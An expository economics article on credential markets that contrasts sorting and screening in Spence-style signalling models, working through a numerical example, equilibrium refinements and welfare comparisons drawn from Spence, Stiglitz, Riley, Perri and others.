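# Sorting and screening in credential markets: when costly signals waste resources and when they keep harmful workers out

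## What separates sorting from screening?

In a credential market, workers acquire certificates, degrees, grades or licences, and employers use these credentials to decide whom to hire and what to pay. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than one million distinct credentials in the United States.

Economists have two main explanations for why a credential raises pay. Under human capital theory, which Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, what people learn at school makes them more productive, and employers pay for it. Under signalling theory, employers pay graduates more because productive people find it easier to graduate, so a degree is evidence of qualities its holder had before enrolling. The two explanations are compatible, and most degrees probably involve some of each. Weiss (1995), in *Human Capital vs. Signalling Explanations of Wages*,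 points out that better-educated workers quit less often, miss fewer days and are less likely to smoke or use illicit drugs. Employers often cannot observe such traits in an applicant, but they can observe schooling, so they have a reason to favour applicants with more of it, whatever those applicants learned.

Suppose a credential teaches nothing and only reveals ability. Whether society benefits from the effort people put into earning it depends on what less able workers would do if employers hired them. In the sorting case, they would do useful work, but less of it, so the credential brings each person's pay into line with their output and changes little else. In the screening case, they would do damage, so the credential can raise total output by keeping them out of the job.

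### Hidden productivity and Spence's model

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can wreck a market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, and the cars left for sale are mostly bad. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, applies the same reasoning to jobs. If employers cannot recognise able workers, those workers may move away or start their own businesses, leaving employers to hire only less productive workers at low wages.

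Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, likened hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before discovering, perhaps after a long period of training, what the worker can do. Until then, the employer can judge the applicant only by visible characteristics. Spence used "indices" for characteristics the applicant cannot choose, such as age, sex and race, and "signals" for those the applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education. A person who goes to university need not think of it as signalling, as long as the higher wage makes the trouble worthwhile.

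A signal carries information only if it costs able workers less than it costs others, whether in money, time or mental strain. Spence called this the critical assumption. If a year of study were equally burdensome for everyone, any pay rise large enough to send able workers to university would send everyone else too, and employers could not tell them apart. Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, suggests two reasons why able workers might face lower costs: people find it less of a strain to study what they are naturally good at, and merit scholarships reduce their bills. Spence noted that a cost difference is not quite enough, because the signal must also be available in suitable amounts. If the only courses on offer are so short that anyone would take them or so long that nobody would, able workers cannot stand out.

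An invented example, with the same proportions as Spence's own, makes the argument easier to follow. There are two types of worker, and each worker knows his or her type while employers do not. Able workers produce θ_H = 100 and make up a share λ = 40% of the population. Less able workers produce θ_L = 50. Everyone can make a visible effort e, which stands for study, examinations and the like. It costs a less able worker e and an able worker e/2, so the able have a cost advantage of 2. The effort adds nothing to anyone's productivity. Employers compete for workers, so they end up paying each one what they expect him or her to produce, and anyone without a job gets 0. (Spence used productivities of 1 and 2 and costs of y and y/2. Multiplying his figures by fifty gives these.)

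### Separating and pooling equilibria

Spence described a feedback loop in which employers base their beliefs about people who acquire a signal on the people they have hired before. Those beliefs determine the wages employers offer, and the wages determine who acquires the signal. The productivity of the new hires then either confirms the employers' beliefs or leads them to revise those beliefs. The market is in equilibrium when the beliefs are confirmed.

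In a separating equilibrium the types choose different signals and employers can tell them apart. Say employers believe that anyone whose effort reaches some threshold e* is able and that anyone below it is not. They pay 100 at or above the threshold and 50 below. Nobody has a reason to stop partway, since that costs something and earns nothing, or to go beyond e*. Every worker therefore compares two options:

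- A less able worker earns 50 with no effort and would net 100 − e* by copying the able. She does not copy if e* is above 50.
- An able worker nets 100 − e*/2 by making the effort and would earn 50 without it. He makes the effort if e* is below 100.

Any threshold between 50 and 100 (1 and 2 in Spence's units) can sustain the equilibrium. Employers find that workers who meet it produce 100 and the rest produce 50, so they have no reason to change their beliefs. They may even think that studying caused the difference. As Autor remarks, that mistake would not disturb the equilibrium, because wages would still match what each group produces.

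Spence's model allows infinitely many possible thresholds. He concluded that if employers judge men and women separately, the two groups can settle at different thresholds even when their abilities and costs are identical and no employer is prejudiced. In his illustration, able men need 1.1 units of education to earn the high wage and able women need 1.9.

In a pooling equilibrium both types choose the same signal, and employers pay everyone the average, which here is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Suppose employers pay 70 to workers who make no effort and 100 only to those whose effort exceeds 60. That effort would cost an able worker more than 30 and a less able worker more than 60, but it would raise the wage by only 30, so nobody makes it. Because employers never meet anyone who has made that effort, no evidence contradicts their view of such workers.

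In another kind of pooling, everyone makes an effort and employers learn nothing from it. Suppose employers assume anyone below a threshold is less able and pay them 50, but pay anyone who reaches it the average of 70. If the threshold is below 20, both types find it worth reaching. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely even if employers learn nothing about the people who meet it.

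### The Riley outcome

With so many equilibria available, the model predicts little until there is some ground for choosing among them. Most later work settles on the cheapest separating equilibrium, in which able workers make just enough effort that the others will not copy them. To find it, look for the effort at which a less able worker is indifferent between copying and staying put:

c(θ_L, e) = θ_H − θ_L

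The left side is what copying costs her, and the right side is the rise in pay it would bring. In the example, e = 100 − 50 = 50. At exactly 50 she is indifferent, and by convention she does not copy. The same effort costs the able worker 25, leaving her with 75. Economists call this the Riley outcome, after John Riley. *Informational Equilibrium* (Riley, 1979) examines whether outcomes of this general kind are viable when buyers know less about quality than sellers do.

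The case for it starts from the fact that employers can undercut higher thresholds. Suppose all employers require an effort of 80 and pay 100, which leaves an able worker with 60 net of effort. One employer then offers 99 for an effort of 60. Able workers accept because they now keep 69. Less able workers stay away because they would keep only 39, and they can get 50 with no effort. The employer makes a profit of 1 on every hire, so the requirement of 80 cannot last. A similar offer would undercut any threshold above 50.

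Undercutting does not rule out pooling. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test called the intuitive criterion, which says that employers who see an unexpected effort should ask who could gain by making it. Suppose everyone is earning the pooled wage of 70 and one worker makes an effort of 40. Even a wage of 100 would leave a less able worker with only 60, which is worse than before, while an able worker would have 80. Employers should therefore believe the worker is able and pay accordingly, and the pool breaks up.

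Not everyone accepts that this settles the question. Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*, found it hard to defend the Cho–Kreps test without also accepting a stricter one by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, under which there is sometimes no credible equilibrium. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, prefers a third test, "undefeated equilibrium", which allows pooling whenever able workers do better in the pool than in the Riley outcome. The tests give different results only when able workers are common. With 40% able, an able worker keeps 75 in the Riley outcome and would get 70 in the pool, so every test selects the Riley outcome. If more than half of the workers were able, the pooled wage would exceed 75 and the results would differ.

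### Output, transfers and the first best

To ask whether signalling is worth its cost, one needs a measure of what society gets out of it. Camboni and colleagues add up the gains of everyone involved. Take a worker of type θ who pays a school a fee f, makes an effort e and earns a wage w:

- the worker gets w − f − c(θ, e)
- the employer gets θ − w
- the school gets f

The wage and the fee each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the sum is θ − c(θ, e), the worker's output minus the cost of the effort. Total surplus is this amount added up over the whole population. A rise in graduate pay or tuition transfers money between people and changes total surplus only if it changes who works or how hard people study. This assumes that running the school costs nothing. If part of a fee covers teachers' time or the rent of an examination hall, that part pays for real resources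 and counts as a cost of signalling.

The first best is the largest total surplus that would be possible if everyone's type were known at no cost. Workers learn nothing from effort in this model, so the first best never includes any. The first best therefore differs between the two cases only in who should work.

### Where the line runs

Camboni and colleagues, who mainly study schools that design credentials for profit, distinguish sorting from screening by the sign of θ_L, the value of a less able worker to an employer. In the sorting case, θ_L is above 0, so employers want both types of worker, at different wages. In the screening case, θ_L is below 0, so a less able worker causes a loss even at a zero wage, as would a careless technician whose mistakes cost more to fix than his good work is worth.

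For the screening version of the example, let a less able worker produce −50 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Sorting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an able worker (40% of workers) | 100 | 100 |
| Output of a less able worker (60% of workers) | 50 | −50 |
| Average output if employers hire everyone | 70 | 10 |
| Whom to employ in the first best | everyone | only the able |
| First-best surplus per head of population | 70 | 40 |
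| Riley effort | 50 | 100 |
| Cost of that effort to an able worker | 25 | 50 |

In the sorting case, every worker adds something, so the first best is to employ them all, which yields 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. In the screening case, the first best is to employ only the able workers, which yields 0.4 × 100 = 40. Hiring everyone would reduce this to 10 because the other 60% do damage.

Sorting and screening differ in what employers need to know. In the sorting case, employers can reach 70 without knowing anyone's ability, by hiring everyone at the average wage. Information about ability would change wages but not output, so a costly signal can only lower total surplus there. In the screening case, an employer who cannot tell the types apart cannot reach 40 by hiring alone. Someone or something has to keep the less able workers out, and a signal is one way to do that.

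The Riley effort changes as well. A less able worker whom employers recognise no longer earns 50. She gets no offer and falls back on 0, so copying the able would gain her the full 100. Camboni and colleagues write the general condition as

c(θ_L, e) = θ_H − max{θ_L, 0}

which gives 50 in the sorting case and 100 in the screening case. The amount of damage drops out of the formula. A worker who would destroy 500 is no more eager for the job than one who would destroy 50, because each compares the same wage with the same fallback, so the same effort deters both.

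The first best assumes knowledge that employers lack, so a market that falls short of 40 in the screening case may still be doing as well as it can. Perri also measures welfare as output minus signalling cost, but he compares outcomes only with feasible alternatives and calls signalling inefficient when it does worse than the pooling that would otherwise occur. By his standard, a costly signal could be efficient and still leave society well below the first best.

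The other qualification is that zero marks the boundary only because Camboni and colleagues assume that people outside the job produce nothing. If a less able worker could produce 60 in some other occupation, then employing her here for an output of 50 would lose society 10, even though her output is positive. θ_L should therefore be compared with what the worker would produce elsewhere. Perri studies a model like this, which Spence had sketched in a 1974 book. It has a skilled and an unskilled job, and less able workers produce more in the unskilled one. Spence's original article has a single kind of job in which everyone is productive, so it belongs to the sorting case. Kenneth Arrow, in an interview that Perri quotes, saw this as its limitation: "It implies that an individual will be productive no matter what." Spence had anticipated the objection. He granted that a signal might help put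 the right people in the right jobs, and said that judging the system would require comparing it with realistic alternatives.

### Other uses of the same words

Readers who go from here to the older literature will find "sorting" and "screening" used in at least three other ways.

In *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, Stiglitz (1975) uses "screening" for any identification of quality, and counts an egg sorter as a screening device. In his opening model, both groups of workers are productive and telling them apart only redistributes income, which is sorting by Camboni and colleagues' definition. According to the Swedish Academy, what Stiglitz analysed in that article is now generally known as signalling.

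A later convention distinguishes signalling from screening by who moves first. In *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) call it signalling when the informed side moves first, as when students choose their schooling and employers respond with wages, and screening when the uninformed side moves first. The standard example of screening is an insurer that cannot see which customers are bad risks. It offers one policy with full cover at a high premium and another with a deductible at a lower premium, and customers reveal their risk by their choice. Riley, reviewing twenty-five years of this research, observed that early authors used the two words almost interchangeably, before this convention arose. Models in which the informed side moves first tend to have too many equilibria, while those in which the uninformed side moves first may have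 none. But the order of moves has no bearing on whether less able workers do harm. In Camboni and colleagues' screening case, students choose their effort before employers make offers, so Stiglitz and Weiss's convention would class it as a signalling model.

Weiss (1995) uses "sorting" to cover both signalling and screening. He counts as a sorting model any model in which schooling is correlated with productive traits that employers cannot see, even if students also learn at school. Evidence of sorting in this sense, such as a wage premium too large to be explained by what students learn, doesn't show whether people without the credential would have been slower at the job or dangerous in it.

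## When every worker is productive, what does a costly signal add?

In the sorting case, employers hire everyone whether or not anyone signals, so output in the running example stays at 70 per head of population. Signalling changes how workers share that 70 and uses up part of it.

Without signalling, every worker earns 70. In the Riley outcome, an able worker keeps 75 after an effort that costs her 25, and a less able worker earns 50. Signalling leaves each able worker 5 better off and each less able worker 20 worse off. Averaged over all workers, the able gain 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the less able lose 0.6 × 20 = 12, so surplus per worker falls from 70 to 60.

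The missing 10 is the cost of the able workers' effort, 0.4 × 25. The loss takes this form in every separating equilibrium of the sorting case. Output does not change, so surplus can fall only by what people spend on effort. Only the able make any:

loss per head = λ × c(θ_H, e)

If employers demand an effort of 80 instead of 50, meeting the requirement costs an able worker 40, and the average loss across all workers rises to 16. Spence pointed out that the higher threshold doesn't improve the sorting, since employers could already tell the types apart with the lower one. A requirement that doesn't help employers distinguish between workers can be just as wasteful. When everyone must make an effort of just under 20 to earn the average wage, the able spend nearly 10 each and the others nearly 20, an average loss of almost 16.

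### When most workers are able

Once able workers make up more than half the population, the pooled wage exceeds the 75 they keep in the Riley outcome, and signalling leaves both groups worse off.

| Share of able workers | Wage without signalling | Effect of signalling on an able worker | Effect on a less able worker | Loss per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | +20 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 70 | +5 | −20 | 10 |
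| 50% | 75 | 0 | −25 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 80 | −5 | −30 | 15 |
| 80% | 90 | −15 | −40 | 20 |

The loss is greatest where able workers are most common, because more people acquire the costly signal even though employers have the least to learn from it there.

The tipping point is one half because the cost advantage is 2. Spence showed that, in general, able workers can gain from signalling only if 1 − λ is greater than 1/g, in the notation used here. If studying cost the less able five times as much as the able, the able could gain as long as they made up less than 80% of the population.

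Able workers who lose from signalling may still be unable to stop. Employers would assume that an able worker who skipped the effort was less able and pay her 50, so she does better to signal and keep 75. Spence remarked that nobody is acting irrationally, though a group acting together might break the pattern. Whether this outcome would last depends on which equilibrium test one accepts. Perri (2011) applies the undefeated-equilibrium test in *Spence Revisited* and so would expect no signalling in the bottom two rows of the table, but the Cho–Kreps test still selects the Riley outcome there.

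### Same wages, different losses

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, called the sorting case "pure signaling" and compared it with other models that produce the same pattern of schooling and pay. Put into the numbers of the running example, two of them look like this:

- In the human capital version, the effort itself raises anyone's output from 50 to 100. An able worker spends 25 to produce 50 more, so the effort is worth making and there is no waste.
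- In the rationing version, 40% of jobs produce 100 and the rest produce 50, whoever does them. Employers give the good jobs to people who have studied. A lottery would produce the same output and save the cost of studying.

In all three models, 40% of people study and earn 100, while the other 60% do not study and earn 50. The models differ in what a worker would have produced with a different amount of schooling or in a different job, which nobody observes. The loss of 10 therefore follows from assuming that effort teaches nothing and that output depends on the worker, and it cannot be inferred from wages alone.

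### Stiglitz's certificate

In Stiglitz's opening example, workers can pay a fee c, the same for everyone, for a perfectly accurate test of their ability. Less able workers don't take the test because it would only confirm that they are less able, so this kind of credential can separate more able workers from less able ones even when it costs both the same.

Suppose the fee is 40 and the other numbers are as before. There are now two equilibria. If nobody takes the test, everyone earns 70. An able worker who took it would earn 100 and keep 60, so she doesn't bother. But if all the other able workers take it, employers assume that anyone without a certificate is less able and pay 50. Now the test is worth taking, because 60 is better than 50. Both outcomes are possible whenever

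θ_H − θ_L > c > θ_H − average productivity

which here means a fee between 30 and 50. Everyone is worse off in the equilibrium with testing, where the able keep 60 and the others 50, than in the one without it, where all of them have 70.

To an able worker in the testing equilibrium, the certificate still looks like a good investment. Stiglitz gives its private rate of return as

(θ_H − θ_L)/c − 1

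With a fee of 40, the private return is 50/40 − 1, or 25%. The gross social return is zero because the test adds nothing to output. The net social return is negative because testing each worker uses up resources worth 40.

If the fee is below 30, the equilibrium without testing disappears. At a fee of 20, an able worker who leaves the pool to take the test keeps 80 instead of 70, so all the able workers take it. They gain 10 each, the other workers lose 20 each, and surplus falls from 70 to 62.

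Workers pay for the information even though employers are the ones who need it. According to Stiglitz, this is because an employer who discovered an able worker could profit only by keeping the discovery secret. Once other employers knew, they would bid up the worker's wage until it matched her output, and the employer who had paid for the research would earn no return on it. The able worker wants everyone to know, because she then collects what Stiglitz calls her "ability rents", the part of her output that she would otherwise share with the people employers group her with.

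### How certification spreads downwards

With more than two types of worker, certification can spread to people who at first had no reason to want it. In a market with four groups of equal size whose members produce 100, 80, 60 and 40, everyone earns the average of 70 when there are no certificates. Then free certificates become available.

1. The workers who produce 100 get certified. The average among the rest falls to 60.
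2. The workers who produce 80 would now earn only 60 without a certificate, so they get one too. The average falls to 50.
3. The workers who produce 60 do the same, which leaves only those who produce 40.

Nobody in the last group gets certified, but employers can still identify them because they are the only workers without a certificate. Stiglitz called this the "Walras Law" of screening information, using "screening" in his broad sense of identifying quality. The workers who produce 60 were better off in the original pool, where they earned 70, and they want a certificate only because more productive workers have one.

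A fee stops the process partway. If a certificate costs 15, the top group still buys it. Workers who produce 80 would keep only 65 after the fee, so they don't buy it while the uncertified wage is 70, but they do once that wage falls to 60. The uncertified wage then falls to 50. Workers who produce 60 would keep only 45 with a certificate, so they go without.

### Why a ban would leave losers

If signalling lowers surplus and leaves output unchanged, it seems that forbidding it could make everyone better off. In the running example, a ban would raise the less able workers' pay by 20 each and cost the able workers 5 each. A payment of about 3.33 from each less able worker would compensate the able workers for their loss.

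Stiglitz replies that nobody could organise the payment. Without the signal, neither the government nor employers know who the able workers are, and anyone could claim to be one. Taxing everybody to pay everybody the same amount would achieve nothing. The signalling outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no feasible change would help some people without hurting others, even though output net of costs is lower than it could be.

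This argument justifies signalling only when able workers gain from it. When the fee for Stiglitz's test is between 30 and 50, or when more than half of the workers in Spence's model are able, both groups would be better off without the signal, so removing it would require no compensation.

Even where the argument holds, it is a weak defence. Stiglitz himself observed that such signalling lowers total income and makes its distribution more unequal, so anyone who prefers equality should judge it undesirable. In the example, signalling lowers average income net of effort from 70 to 60 and opens a gap of 25 between two groups that had earned the same. Someone choosing before knowing her own ability would compare a certain 70 with a 40% chance of 75 and a 60% chance of 50. Anyone who preferred signalling would have to care much more about the 5 each able worker gains than about the 20 each of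 the others loses.

### If able workers can work less or leave

In the calculation so far, everyone works the same amount whatever the wage. Stiglitz compares the pooled wage to a tax on the able that pays for a subsidy to the rest. An able worker who produces 100 and earns 70 in effect pays a 30% tax, and may respond by working fewer hours or choosing a more pleasant job where she produces less. A signal removes this tax. If the signal is cheap enough, the extra output can exceed its cost, and with suitable redistribution everyone can gain.

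Able workers may also leave the market. Suppose each of them could produce 72 working alone. They would refuse a pooled wage of 70, leaving employers with only the less able at 50, and total surplus per head would be 0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.8. In the Riley outcome the able stay, because 75 is better than 72, and surplus is 60. The signal adds 1.2 per head, although every worker is productive. The signal raises surplus whenever the able workers' alternative is worth between 70 and 75. Below 70 they would stay without the signal, and above 75 they would leave even if they could signal.

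Perri and Spence describe signalling with a single kind of job as pure redistribution, whereas Hwang (2016), in *A Signaling Theory of Education under the Presence of Career Concerns*, says signalling improves efficiency in Spence's model. These descriptions are compatible because Hwang gives able workers an alternative good enough to draw them out of the pool.

### If it matters who works with whom

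When jobs differ, information about ability can raise output by matching people to the jobs that suit them. Stiglitz showed that it can also raise output within a single job if people work better alongside others of similar ability. On an assembly line, for instance, slow workers may slow the line more than fast workers speed it up.

Suppose mixing the types costs 25 per worker, so that everyone on a mixed line earns 70 − 25 = 45, and a certificate costs 52. If only one able worker bought a certificate, she would still work on a mixed line. She would earn about 75 and keep about 23 after paying for the certificate, so nobody buys one. If all the able workers bought certificates, employers could run separate lines. The able workers would keep 48 and the others would earn 50, both more than 45. There is too little signalling in this case because most of the benefit of each certificate goes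 to other people. Even if all the able workers did buy certificates, the separate lines would not last, since any one of them could skip the certificate and earn 50 on the slower line.

### If workers do not know their own ability

Someone who knows only that 40% of people are able has no reason to pay for a test. It would give her a 40% chance of earning 100 and a 60% chance of earning 50, for an average of 70, which is what she would earn without it. If she dislikes risk, she would pay to avoid being tested. The private return to information is therefore zero or negative, so the overinvestment disappears. Stiglitz found that people in this position may refuse to be tested even when testing would raise output.

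In *On the Efficiency of a Competitive Equilibrium with Education*, Thompson and Thompson (1975) objected to Spence that more education is a gamble, because a student who enrols may do badly, and a poor result can lower an employer's opinion of her. They saw little reason to think that prospective workers systematically overvalue this gamble. They also argued that there is always too little education once the model determines who the employers are. They tested their model and Spence's on a sample of World War II veterans and reported that theirs did better.

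The first part of the objection is right for students who are unsure how they will do, but it applies less as they become surer, because a student who knows she is able expects to do well. The claim that there is always underinvestment goes much further, and a comparison of two particular models in one sample of veterans is not enough to establish it.

How much a college adds also depends on what was known about students before they enrolled. Kenneth Arrow modelled higher education in 1973 as a filter that "contributes in no way to superior economic performance" and only sorts people for employers. *What Arrow Said About Education in 1973* notes that he immediately denied this was a full account of education. Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, pointed out that the college in Arrow's model provides no new information about students. It admits students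 with good school records, and those with better records are more likely to graduate, so graduates are more productive on average than school leavers as a whole. But among students with the same school record, graduates are no more productive than dropouts. Employers could have learned as much by reading the school records and hiring people at eighteen.

Burdett used the word "testing" only for cases where education creates new information about someone's productivity. That includes self-selection, because students who know their own type reveal it by what they choose, so employers do learn something new from Spence's signal under this definition. In Arrow's version, students might spend years at college to pass on information that already existed, which could be worthwhile if school records were expensive to collect or hard to interpret.

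Spence's 1981 paper includes a model in which schooling both raises productivity and signals it, and some talented people find schooling expensive for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as low family income. If costs depended only on ability, everyone would study too much. Instead, some of the most talented study too little, because employers judge them by their schooling and cannot see that they would be unusually productive. Spence thought their losses could be large.

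### If employers can watch people work

A signal is worth less if employers will soon find out how much each worker produces. If they find out halfway through a career, a less able worker who copies the able gains 25 instead of 50. An effort of 25 is then enough to deter her, and the loss falls from 10 to 5 per head.

Contracts could in principle remove the loss. Stiglitz describes an arrangement in which workers state how able they are and agree to pay a large fine if their output shows that they exaggerated. A less able worker would gain 50 by lying, so an expected fine of more than 50 keeps her honest. The employer pays 100 to the able and 50 to the others, nobody wastes effort, and surplus is 70. In a common but milder version, new employees accept low pay until they have proved themselves, in return for higher pay later. According to Stiglitz, such schemes are limited because people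 are unsure of their own ability, employers measure it imperfectly, and few workers want to risk a heavy penalty for an honest mistake.

In Hwang's model, revealing ability early has a further drawback. Workers whose employers are still judging their ability have a reason to work hard, because good results now raise their later pay. Economists call this incentive career concerns. Everyone in the model works for two periods. Without effort, the able half of workers produce h and the other half produce nothing. Effort a raises any worker's expected output by ka at a personal cost of c(a). Employers set each period's wage in advance and cannot tie it to results.

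If education has already revealed everyone's type, first-period results tell employers nothing new. They do not affect the second-period wage, so nobody makes any effort at work. If education has revealed nothing, a worker who does well in the first period looks more likely to be able and earns more in the second, so everyone makes some effort. Let δ be the weight that workers put on the second period, and C the cost of the education that able workers need to stand out. Total surplus is then

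- with sorting: ½[(1 + δ)h − C]
- with pooling: ½(1 + δ)h + ka − c(a)

Pooling is better because it saves the cost of education and adds extra work worth more than it costs.

The comparison holds only if able workers are willing to stay in the pool; if they would leave, sorting is better, for the reason given above. It also assumes that employers cannot pay for results. If contracts could tie pay to output, workers would have every reason to work hard whether or not their ability was known, and revealing it would do no harm. Hwang doubts that most employers can write such contracts, because much office work has no measure of performance that a contract could rely on.

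## When some workers would do harm, when is a costly signal worth its price?

In the screening version of the example, a less able worker does damage worth 50. If employers hire everyone, output averages 10 per head, which is also the wage. In the Riley outcome, employers hire only the able workers, each of whom makes an effort of 100 at a cost of 50, and surplus is 0.4 × (100 − 50) = 20 per head. This is twice the surplus from hiring everyone, but only half the first-best surplus of 40.

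Employers avoid damage of 0.6 × 50 = 30 per head by not hiring less able workers, and the effort that keeps those workers out costs 0.4 × 50 = 20, leaving a net gain of 10. Able workers receive more than the whole gain, because each keeps 50 instead of 10, while each less able worker loses a wage of 10.

Less able workers have more to gain by copying able workers here, because they get 0 instead of 50 if employers recognise them. An able worker therefore spends 50 on signalling, twice as much as in the sorting case.

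Greater damage raises the benefit of signalling without changing the effort required. If a less able worker destroyed 60 instead of 50, an effort of 100 would still keep her out and leave a surplus of 20. The pool would yield only 4, so signalling would add 16 instead of 10.

### When employers would otherwise hire nobody

If each less able worker destroyed 70, employers who hired everyone would lose an average of 2 per worker before paying any wages. So they would hire nobody, leaving even the able workers idle, and surplus would be 0.

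A shortage of able workers has the same effect. Employers will hire without a signal only if average output in the job, λθ_H + (1 − λ)θ_L, is higher than u, the amount a worker would produce elsewhere. The share of able workers at which the two are equal is

λ₁ = (u − θ_L)/(θ_H − θ_L)

With u = 0, this is 50/150, or one third. Perri derived this threshold and the two that follow, in different notation.

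When fewer than a third of workers are able, signalling always raises surplus. An able worker who signals produces θ_H instead of u and spends (θ_H − u)/g on effort, so she gains

(θ_H − u)(1 − 1/g)

The able worker's gain is 50 in the example, and it is positive whenever the able have any cost advantage. A less able worker gets u with or without signalling, so the able worker's gain is also society's gain. If 20% of workers are able, signalling raises surplus from 0 to 10 per head. Perri (2016) reached a similar result in *Signaling and Optimal Sorting*, where "sorting" means assigning people to suitable jobs. That model has a continuous range of abilities and a yes-or-no credential, but too many people acquire the credential.

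### When the signal costs more than the damage

Once more than a third of workers are able, employers are willing to hire the whole pool. The able would have jobs anyway, so society benefits from the signal only because it removes the less able, each of whom lowers output by u − θ_L. Per head of population, that benefit is (1 − λ)(u − θ_L), and the effort costs λ(θ_H − u)/g. As λ rises, there are fewer people to keep out and more people paying to signal. Benefit and cost are equal at

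λ₂ = g(u − θ_L)/[g(u − θ_L) + θ_H − u]

which is 100/200, or one half.

Able workers have no reason to stop signalling at that point. They compare the pooled wage with what they keep in the Riley outcome, and they prefer to signal as long as

θ_H − (θ_H − u)/g > λθ_H + (1 − λ)θ_L

This holds until λ reaches

λ₃ = 1 − (θ_H − u)/[g(θ_H − θ_L)]

which is 1 − 100/300, or two thirds. There the pooled wage is 50, exactly what an able worker keeps after signalling.

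The three thresholds divide the possible labour forces into four ranges. The table takes one example from each.

| Share of able workers | Surplus per head without signalling | Surplus per head with signalling | Effect of signalling on an able worker | Effect on a less able worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 10 | +50 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | +40 | −10 |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | +10 | −40 |
| 80% | 70 | 40 | −20 | −70 |

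When 60% of workers are able, signalling benefits each able worker but wastes resources overall. An able worker in the pool produces 100 and earns 40. The other 60 covers the damage done by less able colleagues and part of their wages. A signal that costs 50 lets her avoid both losses, leaving her with 50 instead of 40. Society gains only from avoiding the damage, because the wages were a transfer, and that gain is smaller than the cost of signalling.

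When 80% of workers are able, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled. Signalling adds most when exactly one third are able, raising surplus by almost 17 per head. Above that share, employers would find it worthwhile to hire everyone.

### More harm and cheaper signals

The thresholds rise as less able workers become more harmful.

| Output of a less able worker | Employers hire nobody without signals below | Signalling raises surplus up to | Able workers prefer to signal up to |
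|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9% | 17% | 55% |
| −50 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| −200 | 67% | 80% | 83% |

When less able workers do little harm, signalling is wasteful over the range from 17% to 55%, but that range shrinks to about three percentage points when they destroy 200 each. If they do no harm, λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero and λ₃ becomes one half, the tipping point of the sorting case.

Perri calculated the width of each range for a dozen combinations of productivity and cost. In one, able workers produce twice as much in a skilled job as anyone does in an unskilled one, less able workers produce 20% less in the skilled job than in the unskilled one, and the cost advantage is 2. Signalling raises welfare for 29% of the possible values of λ and lowers it for another 29%. For the remaining 42%, able workers prefer the pool. Perri concluded that wasteful signalling isn't the most likely outcome when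 it matters who does which job.

That conclusion treats every share of able workers as equally likely, and nothing in the model supports this. It also relies on able workers staying in the pool whenever they prefer it. If they signal regardless, the wasteful range in his example grows from 29% to 71%.

Lowering the cost of signalling can also reduce surplus. Suppose 70% of workers are able. With a cost advantage of 2, an able worker would keep 50 by signalling but earns 55 in the pool, so she stays in the pool and surplus is 55. If the cost advantage rises to 3, she can keep about 67 by signalling, so she leaves the pool. Employers then turn away the less able, and surplus falls to about 47. Perri calls this result puzzling, since a lower cost of effort is good in itself. But it also leads able workers to signal when surplus would be higher if they didn't.

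A costly signal can also deter less able candidates because they are more likely to fail, even if study is no harder for them. In a variant that Perri takes from a 1983 article by Weiss, an examination costs everyone the same, but less able candidates sometimes fail. If they fail half the time, a cost of 50 deters them because it buys only an even chance of earning 100. Able candidates always pass and keep 50, the same amount they keep when the signal costs them half what it costs the less able.

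### Would able workers stay in the pool?

When more than two thirds of workers are able, the prediction depends on the rule for choosing among equilibria. With 80% able, everyone earns 70 in the pool, while in the Riley outcome able workers keep 50 and the others get nothing. The pool still fails the Cho–Kreps intuitive criterion, for the same reason as in the sorting case. Only an able worker could gain from an effort of, say, 40, so employers would pay 100 to anyone who made it.

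Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, points out that this reasoning selects the Riley outcome no matter how rare less able workers are. If they were one worker in a thousand, the pooled wage would be 99.85, yet able workers would still spend 50 each to distinguish themselves from so few others.

Camboni and colleagues extend a stricter rule called D1, which they trace to Banks and Sobel (1987) and to Cho and Kreps. Under D1, employers attribute an unexpected effort to the type that would find it worthwhile at a wider range of wages. Starting from the pool at 70, an effort of 10 is worthwhile for an able worker at any wage above 75, but for a less able worker only at a wage above 80. Employers therefore assume the worker is able, so even a very small effort would end the pooling. With two types, D1 and the intuitive criterion both lead to the Riley outcome.

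Joseph Stiglitz objected that this reasoning has employers change their minds about the person who makes the effort but not about the people who don't. Cho and Kreps reported his objection in their own article. If all the able workers make an effort of 40, employers will conclude that anyone who makes none is less able, and won't hire her. A less able worker would then get 0 without the effort and could get 60 by copying it, so she copies. Once both types make the effort, employers can pay only the average of 70, and an able worker keeps 50, which is less than she had before.

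*Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposed undefeated equilibrium, which compares whole equilibria, to meet this objection. In Perri's application, less able workers understand that the pool will not survive if the able leave it. The able therefore leave only if they prefer the Riley outcome, which gives the threshold of two thirds. Zeng's rule, "persuasiveness", picks the same outcome when there are two types of worker. Zeng argues that because workers move first, employers should expect able workers to choose whichever outcome suits them better.

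The objection is right that employers cannot believe both that the able have left the pool and that its average quality is unchanged. But competition between employers could still break the pool. An employer might offer 95 to anyone who makes an effort of 40. Able workers would accept because they would keep 75, and less able workers would stay in the pool as long as it paid 70. The employer would earn 5 on each hire until the employers paying 70, having lost their able workers, stopped hiring. The less able would then take the offer too, and the employer would lose 25 per worker on average. Whether the pool lasts depends on whether employers foresee this loss before making such an offer.

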